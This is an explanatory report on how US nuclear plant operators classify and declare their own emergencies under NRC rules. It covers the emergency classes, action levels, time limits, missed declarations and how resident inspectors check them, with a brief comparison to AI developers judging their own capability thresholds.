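# How US nuclear plants declare their own emergencies and how the NRC checks them, with lessons for AI developers

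## Who declares an emergency at a US nuclear plant

Companies run US commercial nuclear power plants under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees the plants. When something goes wrong, the company that holds the plant's licence (the operator), not the NRC, decides whether the plant is in an emergency and how serious it is. The NRC approves the criteria for this formal decision, called a declaration, beforehand and checks how the operator applied them. A declaration starts a planned response in which the operator calls in extra staff, warns state and local officials, and in the worst cases recommends that people nearby take shelter or leave.

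Companies that build advanced AI models also decide for themselves whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a developer or a law has specified in advance as calling for action. The nuclear arrangement is much older, so there is a long record to examine. The NRC first issued guidance on thresholds for declaring emergencies in 1979, according to its *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025).

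### Who decides what

The plant's operator is responsible for what happens on the site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Incident Response*, its duties include returning the plant to a safe condition, classifying the event, notifying the authorities and recommending ways to protect the public. State, local and, in some places, tribal governments are responsible for people and property outside the plant, and they decide whether residents should stay indoors or evacuate. NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, an industry fact sheet, describes the same division of responsibility.

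The NRC does much of its work before an emergency. It reviews the operator's emergency plan, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews the state and local plans. A new reactor cannot get an operating licence until the NRC finds reasonable assurance that the public would have adequate protection. During an event, NRC staff independently assess how severe it is, evaluate the operator's recommendations for protecting the public and offer technical advice. The NRC's chair can also direct the operator's response on the site, but this power is separate from the authority to declare an emergency.

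The operator's declaration has to be right because local governments plan around it. *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*, an NRC regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), requires state and local plans to rely on information from the operator to decide the minimum first steps outside the plant (paragraph (b)(4)). A mistaken declaration can therefore lead the surrounding counties to take the wrong steps within minutes.

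### The four emergency classes

A declaration places the plant in one of four emergency classes. Their definitions refer to the protective action guides of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which are radiation doses at which officials should consider sheltering or evacuating people. In rising order of seriousness, and following the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, the classes are:

- **Unusual Event:** something has happened that could reduce the plant's level of safety or that points to a security threat, but nobody expects a release of radioactive material that would call for action off the site.
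- **Alert:** an event has substantially reduced the plant's safety, or could do so, and any release should stay far below the EPA guides.
- **Site Area Emergency:** plant functions that protect the public have suffered major failures, or probably will, but doses beyond the site boundary should stay below the EPA guides.
- **General Emergency:** the reactor core has suffered substantial damage or soon will, or attackers have taken physical control of the plant, and doses beyond the site could exceed the EPA guides.

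Each emergency class is meant to prompt particular people to act. An Unusual Event readies the plant's own staff. An Alert makes emergency personnel available and gives outside authorities current information. In a Site Area Emergency, the operator staffs its response centres and sends out monitoring teams, and the people who would run an evacuation go to their posts. Only a General Emergency automatically starts protective measures for the public. The lower three classes are largely meant to give responders time to prepare, so waiting for visible harm before declaring one defeats its purpose.

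### How an emergency action level works

These definitions are too loose for someone at a control panel to apply in a few minutes, so each plant has a list of emergency action levels (EALs). An EAL is an observable threshold, set in advance for that site, that puts the plant in a given emergency class. Many EALs are instrument readings, and others are events such as an earthquake, a fire or an armed attack.

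Plants develop their EALs from NEI 99-01, a guide published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The table gives two of the guide's sets of escalating thresholds, one for electrical power and one for radiation dose, as NEI (2024) summarised them for the latest revision. Power matters because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and much of the equipment that removes this heat needs electricity. The power thresholds apply to a reactor that is running or still hot. The "emergency buses" are the electrical circuits that feed the safety equipment, and the doses are projections for a reference point that each site sets.

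| Emergency class | Alternating-current power to the emergency buses | Projected dose at or beyond the reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | None from the outside grid for 15 minutes or longer | No dose threshold |
| Alert | Only one source left for 15 minutes or longer | More than 10 millirem |
| Site Area Emergency | None from any source for 15 minutes or longer | More than 100 millirem |
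| General Emergency | None from any source, and signs of inadequate core cooling | More than 1,000 millirem |

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and its two diesel generators start as designed. If the grid stays down for 15 minutes, the plant is in an Unusual Event, even though its safety equipment has all the power it needs. Then one generator fails. One more failure would now make the plant lose all AC power, and if this lasts 15 minutes, the plant is in an Alert. If the second generator also fails and stays down for 15 minutes, the plant is in a Site Area Emergency. If instruments then show that the core is not getting enough cooling, the plant is in a General Emergency, whether or not any radiation has escaped.

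The doses in the table rise tenfold at each step. The highest, 1,000 millirem (1 rem), is the lower end of the EPA's range of 1 to 5 rem for protective action early in an accident. An Alert begins at 10 millirem, one per cent of that dose.

The ladder of emergency levels for power loss draws on risk studies. NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, a draft of the current revision, says that long losses of all alternating-current power contribute significantly to the estimated frequency of core damage at many reactors. The draft therefore places a total loss of more than 15 minutes at Site Area Emergency and includes the two earlier steps as precursors. It also cites Fukushima Daiichi, where an earthquake and tsunami in 2011 knocked out most of the power and three reactors suffered core damage.

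Another group of thresholds is based on the three barriers that keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system, and the containment building. If the first two have failed and the containment is under threat, the plant is in a General Emergency, even if a dose calculation that assumes the containment leaks no more than its design allows would indicate only a Site Area Emergency. Here again, the plant is meant to declare the emergency before the release.

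The EAL lists for Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency each include a threshold for "other conditions" that, in the judgement of the person in charge, warrant that class. Without it, an operator would have no grounds to declare an emergency in an accident that nobody had foreseen. But a judgement is harder for an inspector to check than a meter reading.

### How the NRC approves the thresholds

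Section 50.47(b)(4) also requires the operator to use a standard scheme of emergency classes and emergency action levels (EALs). *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to discuss its first set of EALs with state and local authorities, reach agreement with them, and obtain the NRC's approval. The operator then reviews the EALs with those authorities every year. To replace the whole scheme, it must apply for a licence amendment and wait for the NRC to approve it. Smaller changes follow a separate process.

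Most operators base their schemes on NEI 99-01 or its predecessors, though they could devise their own because the NRC's guidance is not binding. The NRC endorsed the latest revision in September 2025, and the draft of that revision warns that a scheme built from selected parts of the guide would probably not be approved. Staying close to the guide's text speeds up the NRC's review. It should also lead plants facing similar events to declare the same emergency class, so a reviewer can compare a doubtful declaration with one from another plant.

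The industry therefore plays a large part in writing the thresholds as well as applying them. The task force behind the draft included employees of Exelon, Southern Nuclear and Duke Energy, all of which ran reactors. The 2024 revision dropped several Unusual Event thresholds, including those for leaks from the reactor coolant system lasting 15 minutes or longer and for the unplanned loss of control-room indications with no other problem. It also lowered the classification from Alert to Unusual Event for cases where the reactor fails to shut down when it should and further manual action at the control consoles does not work either. The class rises again if the failure lasts long enough to threaten cooling. NEI argued that such events pose little risk and that plant staff can deal with them without activating all or part of the emergency organisation.

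That may well be right, and the NRC's staff accepted the revision. But an event that required a declaration under the old list may not require one under the new list. Each plant switches only after the NRC approves its new scheme, so counts of declarations from different years, or from different plants in the same year, are not directly comparable.

### The Shift Manager's decision

On each shift, only the Shift Manager, who is in charge of the crew on duty, has the authority to declare an emergency. According to *Emergency Action Levels*, a chapter in an NRC training manual, the crew is responsible for recognising when conditions call for the emergency plan. The Shift Manager then declares the emergency and is responsible for notifying outside authorities.

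If the emergency continues, the operator opens a Technical Support Center at the plant and later an Emergency Operations Facility, which may be some distance away. Each takes over any further classification once it is fully staffed. An Emergency Director there has more time to think and more advisers than the Shift Manager did. The Emergency Director also works for the operator, so the authority stays within the company.

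Classification starts in the control room because the evidence first appears there. A crew is on duty at all hours, and many of the thresholds refer to instruments the crew is already reading. NEI acknowledges in its draft guide that control-room staff may have other critical tasks and very little help when they make the first classification. Plants may put the whole scheme on a wallboard so that nobody has to work through a procedure manual while trying to stabilise a reactor.

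The Shift Manager never needs the NRC's consent to declare an emergency. The operator has 15 minutes to declare, another 15 to notify the state and counties, and up to an hour from the declaration to notify the NRC. County officials may therefore be acting on an emergency before the NRC has heard of it.

### Why the operator decides, and the obvious worry

The best argument for this arrangement is speed. If a reactor is heading towards a large radioactive release, people downwind need as much warning as possible, and calling Washington for permission would delay it. The NRC's training manual gives the potential for a serious radiological accident as the reason the plant notifies outside authorities directly.

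Plant staff are also better placed to interpret the readings. A threshold applies only to a valid indication, so someone has to confirm that an alarming number comes from the reactor and not from a broken sensor. Plant staff do this by comparing related instruments or by going to look. They also know whether the reactor is at power, cooling down or open for refuelling, which determines which EALs apply. An NRC official at headquarters would have to get most of this information from the same crew before declaring an emergency.

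The last argument is that the operator holds the licence and is legally responsible for bringing the plant back to safety, and sharing the decision would blur that responsibility. For example, an operator waiting for the NRC's approval could blame the NRC for the delay. This argument supports the accuracy of declarations less than the other two do, because making the operator answerable for a bad declaration doesn't ensure that it will judge the emergency correctly.

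There is still a concern that the company is judging itself. The Shift Manager works for the company whose plant is in trouble, and a declaration announces that trouble to governments and the public. Thresholds fixed in advance leave less room for self-serving judgement, but an employee still has to accept a reading as real and match it to the list. The NRC can't solve this problem by urging operators to declare an emergency at the slightest doubt, because over-classifying an event can lead to an unnecessary evacuation in which people get hurt.

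### How the NRC keeps watch

The NRC generally holds operators to account through the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), which it has used since 2000 to inspect operating reactors and rate their performance. When inspectors identify a shortcoming, they record a finding and grade its safety significance as Green (the least serious), White, Yellow or Red. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports two Green findings, meaning "very low safety significance", at the Palisades plant in Michigan. Both involved violations of NRC requirements.

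In a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) noted that the agency had "rebaselined" the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) and was revising 47 regulations under a presidential order, and questioned whether it had weighed the combined effect on safety. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the NRC had also proposed a broad overhaul of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight, which would cover existing plants. As of late August 2026, Appendix E still made the operator responsible for declaring an emergency.

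The NRC has three ways to check an operator's emergency declarations. It has resident inspectors, NRC employees who each work full time at a single plant. During an emergency, the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) sends selected plant readings to the NRC. Afterwards, inspectors compare what the control-room staff could see with what the operator declared.

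## What counts as a declaration, and when one is late or missing

To compare what control-room staff could see with what the operator declared, an inspector needs an exact time for each. If a newspaper writes that a plant "reported an emergency at 14:14", that could be when the Shift Manager decided the plant was in an emergency, when someone phoned the county, or when someone phoned the NRC. Federal rules set separate time limits for these steps, and an operator can meet one limit and miss another.

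### Five acts and their time limits

Plant staff first assess an abnormal condition by checking that the reading is genuine and working out what has gone wrong. They classify it by comparing it with the plant's EALs. The Shift Manager, or whoever has taken over that authority, then declares the emergency. The operator notifies state and local authorities, then reports the declaration to the NRC. NRC documents often call both messages "notifications", so readers may need to check who received one.

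Under Appendix E in the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency, all within 15 minutes. That time starts when signs that the plant has passed an EAL become available to "plant operators", which here means individual members of staff, not the company. The operator then has 15 minutes from the declaration to notify state and local authorities. Section 50.72 of the same regulations, which the NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines* (2013) reproduces, requires the operator to tell the NRC immediately after that, and no later than an hour after the declaration. The NRC might therefore not be told until 75 minutes after the first signs.

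Take an invented plant whose EAL list calls for an Alert when a radiation monitor in one of its buildings passes a set reading.

| Time | What happens | Latest time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The reading passes the threshold and appears on a control-room display while the crew is busy with a failed pump | (the 15 minutes start) |
| 14:06 | A member of the crew notices the reading | |
| 14:10 | A second monitor agrees with it, so the crew accepts it as genuine (assessing) | |
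| 14:13 | The Shift Manager finds the matching EAL, which is for an Alert (classifying) | |
| 14:14 | The Shift Manager declares an Alert | 14:17 |
| 14:25 | The operator notifies the state and counties | 14:29 |
| 14:31 | The operator reports the Alert to the NRC | 15:14 |

The crew's 15 minutes include the four minutes before anyone noticed the reading. The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), which introduced the limit for declarations, explains that the clock starts when an instrument reading, alarm, computer display or spoken report that corresponds to an EAL becomes available to any staff member trained to judge it and compare it with the list. That person doesn't need a reactor operator's licence, but chemists, radiation technicians and security guards don't count, because their job is to report abnormal conditions to the control room. If a technician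 with a hand-held meter had found the radiation at 14:02 and phoned the control room at 14:05, the 15 minutes would have started at 14:05.

Some thresholds, such as those for projected doses, depend on a calculation or a laboratory result. For these, the clock starts when the result is available. The NRC expects staff to produce it "with a reasonable sense of urgency", which is looser than a fixed number of minutes, so a slow calculation can delay the start. But staff must check an alarm within the 15 minutes, including the comparison with the second monitor in the example.

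Other thresholds include a duration. A plant that loses grid power at 14:00 reaches the Unusual Event threshold at 14:15 if the power is still off. The crew should have assessed the condition while it waited, so the Shift Manager must declare promptly and does not get another 15 minutes. During the rulemaking, NEI suggested a test for "promptly": if the Shift Manager is on the phone to the fire brigade leader when the time runs out, the Shift Manager should declare right after the call, before doing anything else. The NRC put the substance of this into its guidance. It also encourages operators to declare early once they know they can't correct the condition in time, but does not require this.

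A plant reports to the NRC by calling the headquarters operations officer, normally over a dedicated telephone system. This duty officer takes calls from plants at any hour. Under the NRC's reporting guidelines, a conversation with the resident inspector is not enough, even if NRC staff discovered the problem and told the operator about it. Some plant employees have wrongly believed that it was.

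Together the limits leave little spare time in a fast accident. The NRC's planning assumes that a radioactive release could begin anywhere from half an hour to a day after the event starts. If the first indication came at the start and the operator used its full time at each step, state and county officials would hear of the emergency half an hour after the event started. Sirens and other public warnings are designed to start within about 15 minutes after officials learn that they need to act urgently, so in the worst case the warnings would start after the release had begun.

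The time limit for notification may change. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*, the NRC will consider the 15-minute notification practice in a rulemaking, alongside work on whether protective actions can hurt people more than the radiation would. A separate 2026 NRC proposal would let all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, which gives operators more freedom in how they achieve a required result.

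### The 2011 rule

For many years, declaring an emergency within 15 minutes was only a goal. In 1985, the NRC warned operators about two events in which declarations or notifications came far too late. In 1995, after further delays in real events and exercises, it told its staff that it was reasonable to expect a declaration within 15 minutes. It judged that a delay of that length would have little effect on the response. The goal later became part of the performance figures that operators report under the Reactor Oversight Process.

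Even so, between 2000 and 2009 the NRC identified 13 real events in which an operator failed to declare an emergency or declared it too late. All were Unusual Events or Alerts, and none called for measures to protect the public. Over the same period, operators continued to report high scores for classifying emergencies in drills and exercises, so doing well in practice did not guarantee correct and timely declarations in real events. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many events called for a declaration, and the 13 cases include only the failures that the NRC found.

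The NRC considered making no change, relying on the performance figures, or issuing more guidance. It rejected guidance because there was no binding time limit to explain. The rule it published in November 2011 added the 15-minute requirement to Appendix E and required plants to declare as soon as possible once staff have identified the right class. If the plant meets several EALs at once, the right class is the highest one those EALs indicate. Staff could have read an earlier draft as an instruction to declare on the first EAL they found, and the NRC changed the wording after NEI pointed this out.

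The rule also forbids operators to treat the 15 minutes as a grace period for restoring the plant to avoid declaring an emergency. Suppose that at 14:10 the crew in the example believes that closing a valve will bring the radiation reading down by 14:16. The crew should close the valve, but the Shift Manager may not delay the declaration to see whether this works. Without this clause, an operator could spend the 15 minutes trying to fix the problem before declaring, and if the repair failed, the counties would have lost that time.

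The clause has been harder to interpret for very brief conditions. In its 2024 revision of the industry guide, NEI deleted a section on classifying short-lived events because users found it potentially confusing. Another section, on transient conditions, covers the main points.

The rule requires plants to be capable of declaring an emergency within 15 minutes, so one late declaration does not automatically violate it. The NRC may accept a delay if staff were doing something more urgent to protect the public, the state and counties did not lose their chance to act, and the operator could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the cause. Riverkeeper, an environmental group, asked for a strict performance standard instead. The NRC replied that an inflexible limit could keep staff from taking actions needed to stop the plant's condition from getting worse.

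That is a good reason for flexibility, but the flexibility makes a late declaration harder to judge. An inspector has to reconstruct minute by minute what the crew was doing and decide whether that work could have waited. Inspectors examine each delay case by case under the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), its guidance for grading such failures. If the operator could have foreseen the cause, they also consider whether the emergency plan itself was deficient.

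### What the industry wanted changed

The industry objected most to having a single time limit for all four emergency classes. According to the NRC's *Summary of Public Comments Received on Proposed Revisions*, NEI asked for 30 minutes to declare an Unusual Event, arguing that nobody has anything urgent to do at that level and that the extra time would make declarations more accurate. Entergy, which operated several reactors, wanted 30 minutes for an Unusual Event and 20 for an Alert. Both accepted 15 minutes for a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency.

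The NRC answered that staff don't know which class they are dealing with until they have classified the event, and that an accident may skip the lower classes. This is hard to rebut, because a crew that believed it had 30 minutes might find at minute 20 that it was in a General Emergency. The NRC also argued that how well an operator declares Unusual Events predicts how well it would declare rarer, more serious emergencies, since both depend on the same staffing, procedures and training. That seems plausible, though a crew may move faster when the danger is obvious.

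NEI also wanted the clock to start later, when the information reached a shift supervisor able to recognise that the plant had passed an EAL. Under that wording, the 15 minutes in the example might not have started until someone told the Shift Manager about the monitor. The NRC refused because the change would have allowed a potentially open-ended delay before the supervisor received the information. It wanted slow internal communication to count against the operator's 15 minutes, including any delay in passing information from the plant to a distant emergency centre.

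Several commenters worried about haste. NEI warned that hurried staff would make wrong declarations. The consulting firm ENERCON and the citizens' group Pilgrim Watch feared that the deadline would distract the crew from controlling the accident. The NRC pointed to the flexibility in the rule and added that operators could avoid most conflicts between declaring an emergency and controlling it by having enough people on shift.

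Entergy doubted that the NRC had enough evidence for a new rule. The NRC replied that the number of failures mattered less than their causes, which included poor procedures, too few staff and mistakes by the emergency team. Operators could have prevented all of these. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency, however, supported the limit, calling it "a positive change and long overdue".

### Emergencies found after they ended

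Sometimes staff discover that the plant met an EAL hours or days earlier but no longer does. The event may have ended before anyone could classify it, or a later review may have found that the crew made a mistake. In these cases, operators have often declared the emergency, ended it immediately and then made all the notification calls.

The NRC's staff consider that declaration unnecessary. Under the NRC's reporting guidelines, it is enough for the operator to report the event within one hour of discovering that it should have declared an emergency. The operator should also tell state and local authorities, as agreed with them. The same one-hour limit applies if the operator finds that it declared the wrong class. If it chooses to declare after the fact, it must make every notification that a declaration normally requires. These guidelines have been in use since 2013. *NUREG-1022, Rev. 3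 Supplement 2* (LaFlamme, 2024) clarified a different part of them, on degraded or unanalysed plant conditions.

A declaration is meant to bring people to their posts, so there is little point in making one when they would have nothing to do. But this arrangement complicates the record. Two plants could overlook identical events, and one would later record a declaration lasting a minute while the other recorded only a report. A researcher who counted only declarations would miss the second plant's emergency.

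Promptly reporting a missed declaration does not excuse the original failure. During the 2011 rulemaking, one commenter asked the NRC to exempt events discovered after the fact from the time limit for declaring. The NRC refused because it would still need to ask whether the operator should have recognised the event earlier. The NRC's grading guidance also lists failure to report a missed declaration within an hour of identifying it as an example of a problem that may deserve a separate finding.

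### When the operator should have known

If a time limit starts when someone discovers a problem, an organisation could gain time by not looking hard. The NRC's grading guidance therefore defines the "time of discovery" as the point when the operator "knew or should have known" of a condition. Inspectors use this definition mainly for weaknesses in the emergency plan and its equipment, such as a faulty monitor that an EAL depends on. For declarations during an event, the 2011 rule has much the same effect because the clock starts when information is available, whether or not anyone has read it.

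Suppose a technician sets a monitor wrongly in March, so it would show too late that the plant had reached the Alert threshold. In June a routine log review turns up odd readings, but nobody follows them up. An engineer finds the error in September. Inspectors would date the discovery to June, when the operator missed its first opportunity to find the error. Audits, equipment tests and warnings from other plants can also count as opportunities. The NRC tells inspectors to consider how easy the problem was to find and how specific any earlier warning had been.

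The reporting rules contain similar safeguards. Operators must send the NRC a written report on certain events within 60 days of discovering them. If a technician sees a problem and an engineer reviews it later, the 60 days start when the technician saw it. Operators have a separate duty to tell the NRC about information with significant implications for public safety. The NRC warns in its guidelines that operators can't escape this duty by never deciding that the information is significant. If an operator put effort into evaluating the information, that may show it considered the information significant.

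An inspector can show that staff should have known about a bad reading in June only if someone wrote it down and the log still exists. Hindsight can also bias the inspector's judgment, because an odd number in a log looks much more important to someone who already knows what caused it.

### When the operator takes it back

An operator may also conclude that it didn't need to declare an emergency. It can then phone the NRC again to retract its report and explain why. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives no deadline for this call but says the NRC expects it soon after the operator's engineers or managers finish their review.

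The operator withdraws only its message about the declaration. NEI's guide likewise refers to retracting "the notification of an emergency declaration". By then the operator has called the state and counties, and emergency staff may already have gone to their posts. NEI revised its advice on retractions in 2024 to reflect operating experience.

The NRC keeps a retracted telephone report in its database together with the retraction, so anyone can later judge whether the reasons for retracting it were sound. But if an operator cancels a written event report, the NRC deletes it from the database for those reports. This makes the telephone record more valuable, particularly because a declaration does not by itself require a written report, although the event behind it may.

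Being able to retract a declaration should also make it easier to declare promptly. The training manual describes the usual practice at plants for reports in general, which is to make the report if the crew is unsure whether an event qualifies. The plant can correct an unnecessary telephone report with another call, but an unnecessary emergency declaration is more disruptive because people outside the plant may already have acted on it.

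### Right rule, wrong picture of the plant

Staff can apply the EALs faithfully and still reach the wrong result if they misunderstand what is happening. The NRC gives its inspectors two examples.

In one, a faulty protection signal led the crew to conclude that there was a break in a main steam line, one of the large pipes that carry steam from the reactor system to the turbine. Although every other indication contradicted the signal and there was in fact no emergency, the Shift Manager declared an Alert, as the plant's EALs required for a broken steam line.

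In the other example, staff misread a requirement in their plant's technical specifications, the part of its licence that limits how it may run and sets deadlines for shutting down when important equipment is out of service. They put the plant into the required condition six hours late, and missing the deadline met an EAL for an Unusual Event. Nobody declared one because nobody noticed the mistake until the plant was already in the required condition. By then the emergency had ended, and an operator reports an emergency discovered that late but need not declare it.

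In both examples the NRC reasons that the operator would probably have classified the event correctly if its staff had done the other part of their work properly. The Reactor Oversight Process divides plant safety into areas called cornerstones, one of which is emergency preparedness. If inspectors will record a finding about the underlying mistake under another cornerstone, they evaluate the problem there. Otherwise, they treat the wrong or missing declaration as a failure to carry out the emergency plan. The aim is presumably to correct the cause, because more training on the EAL list would not teach a crew to read its technical specifications.

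The distinction is not clear-cut. The 2011 rule treats assessment as part of the capability to declare an emergency, and assessment ordinarily includes checking a signal against other instruments, which is where the crew in the steam-line example failed. If the error is moved to another cornerstone, someone who reads only the emergency-preparedness findings could overlook an unnecessary Alert or a missed Unusual Event. The decision also depends on the inspector believing that the misdiagnosis was honest, but a crew that was reluctant to declare could leave much the same instrument records and logs.

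## What NRC staff can check while an event is under way

NRC staff can catch a wrong or missing declaration before it does harm only if they see the same evidence as the control-room staff at about the same time. Resident inspectors are best placed to do this because they work at the plant, but they are there for only about a quarter of the week. At other times, the NRC usually first hears of an event when the operator telephones.

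### What resident inspectors see on an ordinary day

The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three, though the NRC can grant exceptions. Residents do most of the agency's direct observation of plants and are normally the first NRC staff to evaluate an event at the site.

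Resident inspectors can move around the plant without an escort. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) requires trainees to qualify for unescorted access at the start of their training. They also learn then how to take an allegation, such as a worker's report that something is wrong at the plant. Trainees can take up a post before they fully qualify, once a supervisor has watched them do routine inspection work and judged them ready, so one of a plant's two residents may still be in training.

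Much of the work is keeping up with what is going on at the plant. According to the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), residents walk through the control room to look for alarms, unexpected readings and worsening trends, and check whether the operator knows about the trends. They read the control-room logs several times a week, attend planning and shift-turnover meetings, and tour the plant. They also review every item plant staff enter in the operator's system for recording and correcting problems. The NRC describes these checks as routine and sets no daily schedule for most of them. It expects them to take 804 hours a year at a two-reactor site, or about 15 hours a week between the two inspectors.

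This background knowledge helps in an emergency. If the grid fails, an inspector who already knows that one diesel generator is out of service will see how close the plant is to an Alert sooner than someone unfamiliar with the plant. The NRC also tells resident inspectors to watch for changes to equipment or alarm settings that the EALs depend on. If someone sets a radiation monitor to alarm too late, an inspector who notices before an emergency could prevent a missed declaration.

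The checks are fairly light, however. An inspector who expects to spend more than about half an hour on one issue should switch to a formal inspection procedure. Inspection reports don't have to describe the routine checks, so an outsider can't tell from the reports how closely a resident inspector was watching a particular monitor.

### What an inspector does when an event starts

Inspection Procedure 71153, the NRC's *Follow-Up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), covers NRC inspectors' first response to an event. The inspector independently assesses the plant's condition and passes the details to NRC managers and risk analysts. The inspector also confirms that the operator classified the event according to its EAL procedures and notified the state, the counties and the NRC on time.

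A checklist for the first few minutes includes reactor power, cooling, electrical supply and any release of radioactive material. It also covers which EALs the operator has declared or is about to declare, and when the plant entered them. A second list, for slightly later, covers which EALs the plant could reach next if conditions get worse. The NRC prints both lists on wallet cards.

Inspectors are expected to keep out of the way in the control room. Normally only one inspector goes in, and stays outside the restricted area around the controls. To enter that area, the inspector has to follow the operator's rules, which may mean asking permission. If the crew refuses and the inspector thinks access is necessary, the inspector asks the operator's management and informs NRC management. Inspectors don't interrupt the crew's work or conversations, and they save questions that aren't urgent for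 later. They can raise an urgent problem with the Shift Manager, quickly and quietly, when this won't disturb the crew. They may interrupt a crew member directly if they think an action could endanger the plant or the people in it.

A resident inspector in the control room is likely to be the NRC's earliest check on a declaration. At the invented plant in the previous section, a radiation reading passed the Alert threshold at 14:02 and the Shift Manager declared an emergency at 14:14. If a resident inspector had walked into the control room at 14:08 on a weekday, they could have seen that two monitors agreed and looked up the same EAL as the crew by 14:10. If the Shift Manager had still not declared an emergency by 14:16, the inspector could have asked whether the Alert threshold applied.

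The NRC warns its inspectors that operators listen to them carefully and may take a side remark as an instruction. A well-timed question from an inspector is therefore more likely to correct a mistake, but it also makes it less clear who made the decision. A Shift Manager who expects the inspector to speak up may also become less careful.

Under the NRC's general inspection policy, an inspector who sees an unsafe practice, or a violation that could lead to an unsafe situation, must tell the operator's staff immediately, even if this weakens a later enforcement case. This presumably applies when the crew has failed to declare a serious emergency. These warnings make the operator's record harder to interpret. If the inspector's question at 14:16 leads to a declaration at 14:17, the operator has met its time limit, and only the inspector's notes would show that the inspector had prompted it.

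### How much of the week two inspectors can cover

An emergency can happen in any of the week's 168 hours. Under NRC policy, sites with two or more resident inspectors should have at least one of them, or a qualified substitute, present during the agency's normal working day, Monday to Friday. The table assumes an eight-hour day and ignores holidays and sick leave.

| Working pattern | Hours with an inspector on site | Share of the week |
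|---|---|---|
| Both inspectors work the same weekday hours | 40 | 24% |
| The same, plus the minimum night and weekend inspection | 41 | 24% |
| The two inspectors never overlap | 80 | 48% |

The last row is an upper limit that no plant is likely to reach. Two inspectors whose hours never overlapped could not attend the same meetings or easily work together, and one would have to work mostly at night or on weekends.

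The NRC requires at least 50 hours of inspection a year at each site outside office hours, meaning weekends, shared holidays and weeknights between about 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Visiting inspectors' hours count towards this minimum. The nights and weekends alone add up to 108 hours a week, or about 5,600 a year, so the minimum covers less than one per cent of them. The NRC tells inspectors to spread these visits out and make them hard to predict, which should discourage night crews from lowering their standards. But 50 hours a year gives the NRC almost no chance of having someone in the building when a particular emergency begins outside office hours.

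The policy also allows a plant to go without a qualified inspector for up to three working days in a row. If those days are Friday, Monday and Tuesday, the NRC does not need to have anyone on site from Thursday evening until Wednesday morning.

If events were spread evenly over the week, an inspector would be on site when about one in four began. The true share may be somewhat higher because maintenance and testing set off some events, and plants may do more of that work during the day. Inspectors can also come in when called, but they would probably arrive too late to observe the original classification.

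Suppose the same radiation reading passes the threshold at 02:02 on a Sunday. If the crew works at the same pace, the Shift Manager declares an Alert at 02:14, the counties hear at 02:25 and the NRC hears at 02:31. By the time an inspector has woken up, driven in and passed through security, the plant has already declared the Alert. The inspector can still check whether the operator should declare a higher emergency class, which may matter more in a long accident.

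Having NRC staff in every control room around the clock would close this gap. Keeping one person there would take at least 4.2 people per site, each working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave or training. That is more than twice as many as most sites have now, and staff would spend most of the extra hours watching a plant run normally.

### Keeping inspectors independent of the plant

Resident inspectors become more useful as they get to know a plant's equipment and people, but friendships with staff could make it harder for them to challenge a Shift Manager's decision. The NRC therefore limits a posting to 10 years, and promotion from resident to senior resident at the same site doesn't restart the count. The head of the NRC's reactor office must approve most extensions.

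The limit used to be shorter, and the current manual still cites a 1998 memorandum on a seven-year relocation policy. A longer posting means fewer handovers and family moves, which helps the NRC keep experienced people. But it gives an inspector three more years to become too comfortable. The NRC also normally doesn't move inspectors in their first four years at a site, so it is clearly trying to balance independence against experience.

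An inspector who has left a plant should not normally return as its resident inspector. A regional administrator can make an exception if the inspector has spent at least four years in other posts. Before doing so, the administrator considers factors such as whether the plant's senior managers have changed and whether the inspector can still be objective.

Other rules limit what inspectors may do for the operator. They may not advise it on improving a draft document or recommend a contractor for work that the NRC regulates. If an operator with an urgent safety problem needs outside help, NRC staff can suggest qualified firms, but only with their managers' approval and a written justification afterwards. Without these limits, inspectors might later have to judge work they had helped design.

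Residents also don't have to announce their inspections, whereas the NRC tells operators about most other inspections in advance. When the NRC's funding lapses, residents continue to inspect plants and respond to emergencies.

These rules address familiarity and conflicts of interest, but it is still awkward for inspectors to publicly contradict people they see every day. Reporting to a regional office and having a colleague at the same site probably make this easier.

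### The call to headquarters

When no inspector is immediately available at the plant, the headquarters operations officer handles the first follow-up until regional staff can respond. This duty officer also alerts NRC managers and other federal agencies. According to the NRC's event procedure, an inspector elsewhere can usually collect the items on the first checklist by telephone in less than 15 minutes. An inspector at the plant takes about as long but can also verify them independently.

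The operations officer hears the crew's account by telephone and can check whether it makes sense. If the caller gives a reading above the Alert threshold but reports only an Unusual Event, the officer can ask why. But if the crew has misread an instrument or left something out, the officer may not notice, because the account can still be consistent. ERDS, a live feed of plant readings, can help once it is running.

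Section 50.72, the federal reporting rule, lets the NRC ask the operator to keep a continuous line open to the NRC's operations centre. The operator must also report at once if the plant gets worse, if the emergency class changes or if the plant behaves in a way its staff don't understand. On the open line, the NRC can follow the operator's reasoning as it develops and question a classification that looked right about twenty minutes earlier.

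All this depends on the operator calling the NRC. If the crew doesn't realise that the plant has met an EAL, it won't report an emergency. Section 50.72 also requires calls about some non-emergency events, such as certain reactor shutdowns, and one of these calls might reveal the mistake. But the operator may have hours to make such a call, and some events that meet an EAL may not require any other call. A missed declaration at night could therefore go unnoticed at headquarters until the event is over.

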